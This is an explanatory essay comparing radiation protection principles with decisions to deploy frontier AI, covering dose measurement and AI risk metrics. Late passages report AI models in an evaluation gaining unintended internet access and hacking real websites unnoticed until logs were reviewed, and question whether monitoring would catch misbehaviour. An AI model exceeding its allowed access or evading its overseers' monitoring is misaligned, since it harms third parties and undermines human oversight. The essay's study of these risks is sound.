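# Justification, optimization and limits: can the principles of radiation protection govern decisions to deploy frontier AI?

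## The three principles of radiation protection and the question they raise for AI

Radiation protection is the science, law and practice that aims to keep ionizing radiation from harming people and the environment. Ionizing radiation, such as X-rays, gamma rays and the particles from radioactive material, carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. Hospitals, power stations, factories and laboratories use it, and no amount of care eliminates the risk. Most countries regulate these uses by three principles. Justification requires that a decision which changes people's exposure do more good than harm. Optimization requires that exposures be kept as low as reasonably achievable. The dose limit is the maximum dose that one person may receive from all regulated sources together. It does not apply to patients.

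The three principles come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), and their current wording is in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 103, 2007). Developers and governments now face a similar choice with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They have to decide whether to deploy a useful technology that may seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk. Whether the same principles could govern that choice is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how each one works in detail.

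### Radiation, health and the units of dose

Radiation damages health in two ways. A high dose kills or disables cells, and if enough cells in one tissue fail, the person suffers an injury such as a skin burn. Specialists call these injuries deterministic effects, or tissue reactions. They appear only above a threshold dose, because too few cells die at lower doses for the injury to show, and they become more severe as the dose rises further. ICRP judges that no tissue loses function to a clinically relevant degree at absorbed doses up to about 100 milligray. One gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue.

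By contrast, whether radiation causes cancer in a given person is a matter of chance. Radiation can alter a cell's DNA in a way that leads to a tumor years later. A larger dose makes the cancer more likely but not more severe. Effects of this kind are called stochastic effects, and they also include heritable disease in the children of exposed people. The evidence for heritable disease comes from animal experiments. Nobody has shown it directly in humans, and ICRP includes it as a precaution.

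Regulators use the sievert to add up doses of different kinds. A dose in sieverts is the energy absorbed per kilogram, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs that receive it. One sievert is a large dose, so most everyday figures are in thousandths, or millisieverts (mSv). Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year, according to a United Nations estimate. Roger Clarke, then ICRP's chairman, used that estimate as a benchmark for other doses in ICRP's *The Evolution of the System of Radiological Protection*, a memorandum that preceded the 2007 recommendations. An older unit, the rem, is still common in the United States. One sievert equals 100 rem, so 1 mSv equals 100 millirem.

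*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that at doses below a few hundred millirem, it becomes far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. For these doses, ICRP assumes a linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and even the smallest dose adds some risk. Under this assumption, no number separates safe from dangerous, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. ICRP derives its whole system from this point. If tissue injuries, which occur only above a threshold dose, were the only concern, a single limit below that threshold would be enough. But a person whose dose stays under the limit still bears some risk of cancer, so we can still ask why that person should bear it at all and whether it could be smaller.

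### How the system took shape

The International Congress of Radiology set up ICRP in 1928 as the International X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee, and it took its present name in 1950. It is an independent charity with no legal powers. At the time of Publication 103, its main commission had twelve members and a chairman, mostly biologists and physicians, and about a hundred scientists were working on its reports at any one time.

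ICRP's first recommendations protected medical staff by limiting the hours they spent with radiation sources. ICRP now estimates that this rule corresponded to a dose of about 1,000 mSv a year. In 1934 it recommended values that implied a safe threshold, at roughly ten times today's annual limit for workers. By 1954 epidemiologists had found more cancers than expected among American radiologists and the first signs of excess leukemia among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Since nobody could show whether a safe dose existed, ICRP advised making "every effort" to reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level".

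ICRP later relaxed this wording, to "as low as practicable" in 1959 and "as low as readily achievable" in 1966. In 1973 it adopted "as low as reasonably achievable", with economic and social considerations taken into account. That phrase gave optimization its usual name, ALARA, and allowed for cost, which the 1954 advice had not.

Publication 26, in 1977, first combined justification, optimization and individual limits, in what ICRP then called a system of dose limitation. It also contained ICRP's first numerical estimates of cancer risk, which made it possible to optimize by calculation. ICRP recommended cost-benefit analysis to answer the question, in the words of its memorandum, "How much does it cost and how many lives are saved?" The calculation relied on collective dose, the sum of the doses received by everyone whom a source exposes, which doesn't show how the dose is distributed.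 A thousand people with 1 mSv each and ten people with 100 mSv each have the same collective dose, one person-sievert, though few would call the two outcomes equally fair. ICRP tried to correct for this by assigning a higher cost to each unit of dose as a person's dose rose, but, according to Clarke, practically no country adopted the method.

By 1990, ICRP had raised its estimates of cancer risk, partly because of longer follow-up of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors. When it revised its recommendations that year in Publication 60, it added the constraint, a planning ceiling on the dose or risk from a single source, set below the individual limit. A planner may look for the best balance of cost and protection, but only among options that keep everyone under that ceiling. Publication 60 also separated "practices", which are types of activity that add exposure, from "interventions", which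 reduce existing exposure.

The result was hard to follow. Clarke counted nearly 30 numerical values across ten reports, based on about six different kinds of reasoning. The memorandum proposed a simpler scheme in which governments would settle justification in advance and ICRP's system would consist of constraints followed by optimization. Constraints would replace a long list of other terms, including the dose limits for workers and the public. After two public consultations and eight years of discussion, ICRP instead chose the three-principle structure for a second time. It adopted Publication 103 in March 2007 with all three principles intact and described the outcome as more continuity than change.

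### From advice to law

ICRP issues recommendations, which become law through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The IAEA's governing body requires its Basic Safety Standards to take these recommendations into account. The 1977 recommendations led to new standards in 1982, and the 1990 recommendations led to new standards in 1996. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection* (Romera, Núñez and colleagues, 2025) describes the division of labor. A UN scientific committee founded in 1955 assesses the effects of radiation, ICRP recommends how to protect people, and the IAEA turns both into standards, which nine international organizations now sponsor jointly. National regulators set the remaining rules. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) points out that many IAEA standards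 are not legally binding and that they leave the specific thresholds to each country.

In 2007 ICRP could claim that virtually all national rules on radiation rested on its advice, though most still followed its 1990 recommendations, Publication 60. Some countries were further behind. According to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA 2019), the United States had just finished a long revision of its rules when Publication 60 came out and chose not to reopen them. In 2009 American officials were still considering whether adopting the 2007 recommendations, Publication 103, would be worth the cost. In Britain the Health Protection Agency (HPA) reviewed the biology, the dose calculations and the system of protection in Publication 103. It left aside ICRP's new material on the environment except where it touched public health, because the rest was outside its remit.

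A country can also depart from the advice on purpose. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to abolish the ALARA requirement while keeping its dose limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Operators would instead follow a "graded approach", with stricter measures as workers' doses come closer to the limit. The US Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The commission was still preparing the change in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that it was lowering safety standards. The change would keep the third principle, limits, in American law but remove the general duty that goes with the second, optimization.

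### The wording and order of the principles

Under the principle of justification in Publication 103, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". ICRP explains that the benefit, to individuals or to society, must be large enough to offset the harm. The principle applies to decisions that reduce exposure as well as those that add it, because evacuating a town or digging up contaminated soil also does harm.

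Optimization means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses "as low as reasonably achievable, taking into account economic and societal factors". ICRP wants the best protection that the circumstances allow, and the option that provides it may not have the lowest dose.

The third principle is that the total dose to any individual from regulated sources in planned situations, except medical exposure of patients, "should not exceed the appropriate limits recommended by the Commission". Regulators set the legal limits, guided by ICRP's recommendations.

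Justification comes first. Optimization applies only to situations already judged to be justified, and the limits apply to the sum of doses from practices that have passed the same test. For a new type of nuclear reactor, a government first decides whether it expects a net benefit, counting costs, other hazards and the value of the electricity as well as radiation. If the answer is no, better shielding alone does not justify the project, although a changed design could go back for a new decision. If the answer is yes, the designers and the regulator choose a constraint, list the possible protective measures and carry out the best one. They repeat the exercise as technology and circumstances change. The limit is a further check on the total dose each worker or neighbor receives. Staying under it does not make an activity justified or show that the operator has done enough.

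ICRP calls the first two principles, justification and optimization, source-related, and the third, dose limits, individual-related. A source can be a single X-ray machine, a whole power station or a type of procedure. Justification and optimization apply to the source because the person in charge of it can judge its benefits, change its design and estimate the doses it gives to everyone around it. But somebody who lives near two facilities receives a dose from both, and neither operator has to include the other's dose in its estimates. Only a limit on the person's total dose covers that case. That limit alone, however, would allow one plant to expose a very large number of people for a trivial purpose, as long as each of them stayed below it.

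In practice the distinction between the two is less clear. ICRP concedes that it is usually impossible to measure a person's total dose from all regulated sources, especially for members of the public. Employers have better records for their workers. Regulators therefore rely heavily on constraints, which give individuals some protection in decisions about a single source. ICRP presumes that one source will generally dominate a person's exposure, so that a well-chosen constraint on it gives adequate protection.

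### Planned, existing and emergency situations

Publication 103 replaced the earlier division into practices and interventions with three exposure situations. In a planned situation, someone deliberately introduces and operates a source, such as a reactor or a hospital scanner. In an existing situation, the exposure is already there when somebody has to decide about controlling it. Radon gas in houses is the standard example, and land contaminated by a past accident is another. An emergency is an unexpected event, accidental or malicious, that calls for urgent action.

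Justification and optimization apply in all three situations. In an emergency or an existing situation, justification concerns the remedy, and optimization uses a reference level, a dose above which authorities should not plan to let people remain. Dose limits apply only in planned situations, and ICRP further restricts them to doses that people are expected to receive with certainty.

An accident at a planned facility is a potential exposure, which may not happen and so has a probability as well as a size. The designer must estimate how likely the event is and add safeguards to match. Instead of a dose limit, ICRP uses a risk constraint, which caps an individual's risk from one source. That risk depends on the chance that an unintended event delivers a dose and the chance that the dose then causes harm.

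### Frontier AI and the decision to deploy it

A frontier model is a program that a developer trains on very large amounts of data. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or disable essential computer systems, or it might act against its operators' intentions and they might fail to stop it. Catastrophic risk usually means the risk of very severe and widespread harm, from mass casualties up to human extinction, though laws and companies set different thresholds. Behrens and Özcan describe the potential harm as hard to predict, irreversible and large in scale, with effects that can cross borders.

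Deploying a model means deciding who may use it and on what terms. The most restricted form is internal use, in which the developer's own staff and systems run the model, for instance to write code or help build its successor. Outsiders may not know the model exists, though a theft or a loss of control could still affect them. With limited access, the developer admits selected customers, testers or government agencies. General release opens the model to the public through an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so it can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and others can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model whatever the developer later decides.

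### Proposals to learn from radiation and nuclear safety

Some authors have already suggested that AI governance could borrow from radiation protection. The book by Romera and colleagues is mainly about using AI in reactors, clinics and emergency response, but in their introduction the four editors review how the world came to govern radiation. They cover the UN scientific committee, the IAEA, independent national regulators, binding treaties on nuclear accidents and waste, and ICRP's "extraordinarily prudent" paradigm of limits, justification and optimization. They then remark that some aspects of these approaches could serve as a reference and inspiration for governing AI. The suggestion takes up one sentence, and the introduction does not specify which aspects. The editors may find the institutions most worth copying, since most of their review concerns them.

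Behrens and Özcan, writing for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compare AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, four industries that can harm the public and have long experience of managing risk. They found a common pattern in which government agencies define the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's advantages against its potential harm, companies must demonstrate that their products meet it, and outside inspectors check them at the start and again later. In AI they found mostly self-governance by companies and voluntary commitments, with loosely defined triggers and responses. They wrote while the 2023 US executive order on AI was still in force, and governments have made new rules since.

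The nuclear chapter deals mainly with reactor accidents. American operators must show that the chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. France applies a stricter figure for reactor failure. Britain relies less on numbers and more on a duty to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Parts of the ICRP system are recognizable in these rules, above all in the weighing of advantages against harm and in the British duty, which resembles optimization. But the chapter mentions ICRP only as a body that sets guidelines, and neither the chapter nor the introduction by Romera and colleagues works out what each of the three principles would require of a company about to release a model.

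ICRP's definitions seem to fit AI well in some places and poorly in others, though this is an inference that ICRP itself never made. Releasing a model is a deliberate act and in that respect resembles a planned exposure situation. Open-weight models already in circulation look more like an existing exposure situation, since any control comes after the fact. A catastrophe caused by a model would be a potential exposure, so the risk constraint fits it more closely than the better-known dose limit does.

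Two conditions are harder to meet. The first is that the situation must be planned. The three principles apply together only in planned situations, where, according to ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, people can reasonably predict the size and extent of exposures before they occur. If Behrens and Özcan are right that the harms of advanced AI are poorly predictable, a frontier model may not qualify. The second condition is that a "source", as ICRP uses the word, must deliver a potentially quantifiable dose. ICRP warns operators against dividing one source into several to escape protective action, and a developer could do much the same by treating each version of a model as a separate case. A radiation regulator can challenge this by adding the doses back together, but AI has no agreed unit for such a sum.

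## What dose measures, and what could take its place for AI

All three principles of radiation protection depend on the same quantity, effective dose, which is measured in sieverts. A government weighs the dose from a practice against its benefits, an operator tries to reduce it, and a regulator caps it for each person. AI has several possible counterparts, but each lacks at least one of the properties that make dose useful.

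### From absorbed dose to expected harm

Equal absorbed doses, measured in gray, do not do equal damage, so ICRP applies two corrections, which Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection*, set out. The first is a radiation weighting factor. It is 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons, and 20 for alpha particles, which release their energy much more densely. Multiplying by this factor gives the organ's equivalent dose. The second is a tissue weighting factor, which approximates the organ's share of the total harm when radiation reaches the whole body evenly. The lungs, stomach and breasts count for 0.12 each, the liver for 0.04 and the skin for 0.01, and the factors for all tissues add up to 1. The sum over all organs is the effective dose:

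effective dose = sum over organs of (tissue factor × sum over radiation types of (radiation factor × absorbed dose))

Suppose a worker breathes in dust that delivers 1 milligray of alpha radiation to the lungs and nothing elsewhere. The equivalent dose to the lungs is 20 mSv, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an effective dose of 2.4 mSv. If the same worker also receives 3 mSv of gamma rays over the whole body, the total is 5.4 mSv.

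A risk coefficient then turns dose into expected harm. ICRP started from the extra cancers among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. It roughly halved the risk per unit of dose, assuming that small or slow doses do less damage per unit than a single large one, and averaged the results over seven Asian, European and American populations. It also allowed for non-fatal cancers, years of life lost and heritable disease. The resulting "detriment" was 5.7% per sievert for the whole population and 4.2% for people of working age. ICRP uses 5% per sievert as an approximate risk of fatal cancer. At that rate, the worker's 5.4 mSv carries a risk of about 0.027%, or one in 3,700.

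### Measuring, adding and assigning doses

Nobody measures effective dose directly. A worker's badge records a related quantity. In the Health Protection Agency's review, *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*, Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009) note that badge readings generally overestimate effective dose for gamma rays but can underestimate it for neutrons. For material inside the body, specialists estimate the dose from urine samples or organ measurements, using models of how the substance moves and decays. They count the dose that an adult will receive over the next 50 years as if it all arrived in the year of intake. For plutonium-239, less than a tenth of that dose usually arrives in the first year.

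Doses from different sources and kinds of radiation can then be added together, although ICRP advises regulators not to combine a person's occupational, public and medical exposures. A regulator can assign the total to a named worker and compare it with a limit. But the total describes a "reference person", averaged over both sexes, and the risk coefficient also averages over ages, so a real person's risk may be higher or lower. Harrison and colleagues, in the full ICRP report, *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (2021), therefore call effective dose only an "approximate indicator of possible risk". They defend the averaging because it allows one set of rules for everybody, but recommend organ doses and more specific risk models for estimating radiation's effect on a particular individual.

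Adding doses across people gives a collective dose. If a billion people each receive 0.001 mSv, the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts, which implies 50 deaths at a risk of 5% per sievert. Each person's added risk is one in 20 million, and no study could detect 50 deaths among the many millions of other cancer deaths. ICRP advises against this calculation because the uncertainties make the answer more misleading than informative. It prefers to use collective dose to compare options, such as giving larger doses to a few workers or smaller doses to many. Cooper and colleagues add that the difference between two options matters more than either total, and that comparisons of waste disposal options should ignore doses more than 500 years ahead.

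### The linear no-threshold debate

Adding doses in this way requires the linear no-threshold model (LNT). If risk is proportional to dose, an extra millisievert adds the same risk however much the person has already received. If there were a safe threshold, the same millisievert might do nothing to one neighbor of a power station and harm another who was already close to the threshold. The operator could not then estimate the harm from its own station without knowing everyone's other doses.

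The evidence for a straight line is good only at higher doses. According to Harrison and colleagues, excess cancers rise roughly in proportion to dose from about 50–100 milligray up to a few gray. Below that range the model is an extrapolation, and Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, that it probably overstates the risk. They conclude that studies have generally not found statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when the dose arrives slowly. Studies in parts of Kerala in India and Ramsar in Iran, where natural radiation is unusually high, have found no conclusive increase in cancer. The review also cites evidence that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, which could make a slow dose much less harmful than a fast one of the same size.

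This is weaker evidence against LNT than it may seem. At 5% per sievert, 100 mSv adds half a percentage point to a person's risk of dying of cancer, in countries where roughly one person in four dies of it. A study can easily miss an increase of that size. The Health Physics Society, an American professional body that the review quotes, says effects observed below about 100 mSv are "not statistically different from zero", which is compatible with a small real effect or none.

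Some studies of workers also suggest that ICRP may underestimate the risk at low doses. INWORKS pooled the records of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. In its 2023 results, the death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray of accumulated dose. For doses below 100 milligray, the increase per gray was roughly twice as large, though with a wider margin of error. The researchers had no direct records of smoking, so the study is not conclusive. Earlier British data, which Cooper and colleagues discuss, hinted that ICRP may be wrong to halve the risk at low doses, in which case its coefficient would be too low.

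Wagner and colleagues wrote for the US Energy Department's nuclear office, after the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider LNT. They acknowledge that the science is unsettled. Their argument is partly about cost, because even a small assumed risk can justify expensive precautions. The commission's proposal to drop ALARA is based on similar reasoning.

A regulator can doubt LNT and still have reasons to keep it. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, reviewed the epidemiology in 2018 and found no alternative that was more pragmatic or prudent. Cooper and colleagues favor LNT partly because it encourages justification and optimization, which would have little purpose at low doses if those doses were harmless. It also keeps the arithmetic simple enough for an operator to use. These arguments concern how to run a system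 of protection, and they would still hold if the true dose-response curve bent somewhat. Good evidence of a threshold well above everyday doses would be harder to reconcile with them.

### Potential exposure and the problem of rare events

The doses discussed so far are ones that regulators expect people to receive. For a potential exposure, such as an accident, the calculation also has to include the probability that it happens. Suppose a plant has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would give a neighbor 100 mSv. At 5% per sievert, the neighbor's annual risk of a fatal cancer from such an accident is one in two million. A routine dose of 0.01 mSv a year carries the same risk.

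The two cases are otherwise quite different. Inspectors can check the routine dose by monitoring the plant's releases, but they cannot check the one-in-10,000 figure that way because nearly every year passes without an accident. If an accident happens, it affects the whole town at once, and people close to the plant may receive doses high enough to cause tissue injuries, which the 5% coefficient does not describe.

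An AI catastrophe would resemble the accident. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might run for years without doing so, and those years would provide little evidence about the size of the risk. Some other AI harms are closer to a routine dose. Fraud and ransomware happen every day and leave records of losses, which is one reason the most developed estimates of AI risk concern cybercrime.

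Reactor engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it down into failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and people, many of which have a track record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not yet possible for frontier AI, because analysts cannot list the events to which they would assign probabilities. Insurers commonly model total losses as the sum over a random number of events, each with a random size. Estimating either the number or the size requires some idea of what the events are. The paper notes that medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that now make the side effects of drugs countable.

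Under one proposal, one group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Its proponents accept that some events would still go unimagined. American insurers already use a similar method for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

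It is hard to show by testing that a failure is unlikely, even when the type of failure is known. Current methods search for inputs that make a model behave catastrophically, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, but there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

### Training compute and capability scores

An AI counterpart to dose would have to be measurable, add up across sources, and apply to an individual person. The proposals for measuring AI risk were not written with these requirements in mind, so how well each one meets them has to be inferred.

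Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest candidate to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, uses it in a model bill on strict liability, which would cover general-purpose systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But compute cannot be usefully added across models, since two half-size models are not equivalent to one large one, and, unlike dose, it is not received by any particular person. It describes the source, much as thermal power describes a reactor, and leaves out both the safeguards and the people nearby. The bill seems to reflect these limits, since it uses compute only to decide which models are covered and defines catastrophe separately, by outcomes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

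Capability scores are closer to the danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average. In 2026, GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The score also rises with the amount of text the model may process during an attempt, with no sign yet of leveling off, so a result means little unless the testers fix that amount.

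Tests also become less informative as models improve. Models now solve about 93% of the tasks on Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, so it can show little further progress. Scores on different tests cannot be summed, because AI has no equivalent of the weighting factors that put alpha particles and gamma rays on one scale. Like compute, a score describes the model and not a person's exposure, which depends on who can use the model, for what, and with which safeguards.

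### Expected deaths or damage

Expected harm comes much closer to serving the purpose that dose serves in radiation protection. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Every step of an attack has to work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. They first estimated each factor without AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A simulation drew repeatedly from these estimates to produce a range for annual damage.

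Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached provided the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then discussed the results with the others and answered again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

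In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities, such as how many more attackers there would be, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average should presumably have been less certain, but the correlation between distance from the average and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and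 published them so that critics could see where they disagree.

Anterola and colleagues apply the same approach to cybercrime overall and add a factor for the form of release. General access through a programming interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and open weights can count as more. This factor is the closest thing to an exposure term in the AI literature considered here, because it separates what a model can do from how far the danger reaches. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

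Most of the inputs are the paper's own illustrative choices, and the $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. The paper's firmer conclusion is that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview exceeds the benchmark even at the low end of the range for cybercrime. It concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number.

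Expected damage, then, is estimated rather than measured. Estimates in dollars can be added across types of attack, but not reliably across models, because a criminal who already has one capable model may gain little from a second. The harm from two releases may therefore be much less than the sum of the harms from each alone. It may also exceed that sum if attackers can combine the models. Radiation regulators avoid this problem by using LNT, under which the risks from separate doses add.

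Expected damage is also a total for society rather than a measure of harm to each person, so it corresponds to collective dose, not individual dose. Like collective dose, it hides how harm is distributed. A loss of $1 billion spread over millions of bank customers counts the same as one that closes a single city's hospitals. To measure individual risk, an analyst would need to know who the likely victims are, which is roughly what a map of doses around a power station shows.

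### The probability of catastrophe

For the worst outcomes, some people estimate a probability directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 respondents to a 2023 survey of AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The audience at the event, a talk at Harvard, gave a median of about 50% to a similar question, but people who attend such a talk are not a random sample. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by prominent individuals from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that they do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

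Wording can greatly change the results of this kind of survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median forecast of when AI will match human workers shifted by more than 69 years depending on how researchers framed the question.

Unlike the others, this measure can give a risk for each person. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the event, and nobody has to identify the victims. But the surveys cover all future AI together and give no figure for one company's model or for one year, so a regulator could not use them to decide on a release. Separate figures for each model would be hard to add up, because models trained in similar ways may fail in similar ways.

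Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 does assess particular models. Its section on misalignment, meaning model behavior that conflicts with what people intend or find acceptable, defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment across a wide range of situations, and from unknown misalignment in narrow ones. Each part is the probability that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. The structure resembles a calculation of potential exposure, but Anthropic mostly fills in the terms with words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

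In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an "accounting identity", which is true by definition and helps only if somebody can measure the terms. Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic noticing, and Anthropic accepts that several other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but is skeptical of the evidence for it and questions whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch serious misbehavior. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it later reviewed its records.

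Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later document on its models, Anthropic attributed the rating to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A worker's recorded dose, by contrast, normally rises because the worker has received more radiation.

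The fraction left unmitigated is also hard to know. The August report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the company downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. The outside evaluator METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support rating the risk from AI-automated research "very low".

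## Justification of radiation practices: who decides that the benefit exceeds the harm

To justify a radiation practice, someone has to compare its benefits with its harm to health. Effective dose, expressed in sieverts, helps measure the harm, but the value of electricity or a medical diagnosis can't be expressed in the same unit. Governments have handled this mainly by deciding who makes the comparison and what they must consider.

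Britain has a separate law on justification, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004). It originally required a type of practice to have economic, social or other benefits that justified its possible harm to health, but did not specify how large the benefits had to be relative to the harm. Since April 2018, the benefit to individuals or society has had to outweigh the health detriment. The UK Government's guidance of the same title (2019) defines health detriment as the loss of length and quality of life in an exposed population.

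An operator who works out whether thicker shielding is worth the money is doing optimization, which takes the practice as given. The calculation still has some bearing on justification because, as the IAEA's *Justification and optimization* points out, the government should consider how far operators can improve protection.

A practice can be justified without being the best option. British applicants need not compare their practice with others that offer the same benefits, so a reactor could be justified even if wind farms would supply the same electricity with less harm. ICRP also requires only a positive net benefit, and regards the search for the best alternative as beyond the responsibility of radiation authorities.

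### Why governments decide, and why they decide about types

A decision about a reactor involves electricity supply, jobs, carbon emissions and waste, and an expert on radiation doses has no special authority on most of these. The operator knows more about the project but has a financial interest in the decision. The IAEA's Basic Safety Standards make the government or its regulator responsible for ensuring that only justified practices are authorized. In England, too, the government decides which practices to allow, and the businesses that carry them out must keep exposures down, according to the UK Government's *Radiological protection of people and the environment*.

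A government may also have an interest in the answer, especially if it wants more nuclear power. Since a 2018 amendment, British law has therefore required the deciding minister to be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice. Because the energy department makes nuclear policy, the environment department, Defra, took over decisions on reactors in 2020.

The decision covers a "class or type" of practice, so the government doesn't have to repeat the comparison for every factory or power station. Because anyone can then rely on the decision, a trade body often applies for the whole industry, as the Nuclear Industry Association's *First UK reactor design submitted for justification* explains. The uses within a class should have broadly similar benefits and harms. The guidance gives industrial radiography, in which firms use X-rays or radioactive sources to inspect materials,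 as an example of a broad class. Nuclear power is usually too broad to be a single class, because reactor designs can differ substantially.

Waste disposal and decommissioning count as parts of the practice that makes them necessary. They never need separate justification, even if the original decision overlooked them. Once the waste exists, somebody has to deal with it, so its harm should be weighed before the practice begins.

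### The British procedure

Anyone may apply for a decision on a new practice, and there is no fee. The applicant describes the practice and appraises its economic, social, environmental and safety effects, including those of waste and decommissioning. The applicant must also assess the health detriment to workers and others, which may include potential exposures from accidents. The guidance recommends applying before spending significant money.

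The minister, whom the law calls the Justifying Authority, must consult nine public bodies, including the nuclear, health and environmental regulators. The minister can also demand relevant information from anyone who holds it, consult the public, or hold an inquiry into a major or contentious practice. A decision in favor takes effect through secondary legislation and may carry conditions. To build or operate anything, a company still needs the relevant licenses and permits, which deal with optimization and dose limits.

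Practices carried out in Britain before 6 February 2018 generally count as existing ones and can continue without a fresh decision. Anyone may ask for a review of an existing practice, but only on the basis of new and important evidence about the practice itself or other techniques that serve the same purpose. The government decides whether to hold a review, and if it finds the practice unjustified, it can set a date by which the practice must stop. So although a new applicant can ignore the alternatives, a better alternative that appears later may be grounds for reopening the decision.

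### The Rolls-Royce small modular reactor

The latest reactor to complete this procedure is a pressurized water reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR that produces 470 megawatts of electricity. The Nuclear Industry Association applied in July 2024. The UK Government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR* defines the practice as generating power with this design, using low-enriched uranium fuel. The definition leaves out the location, the number of reactors and the source of cooling water.

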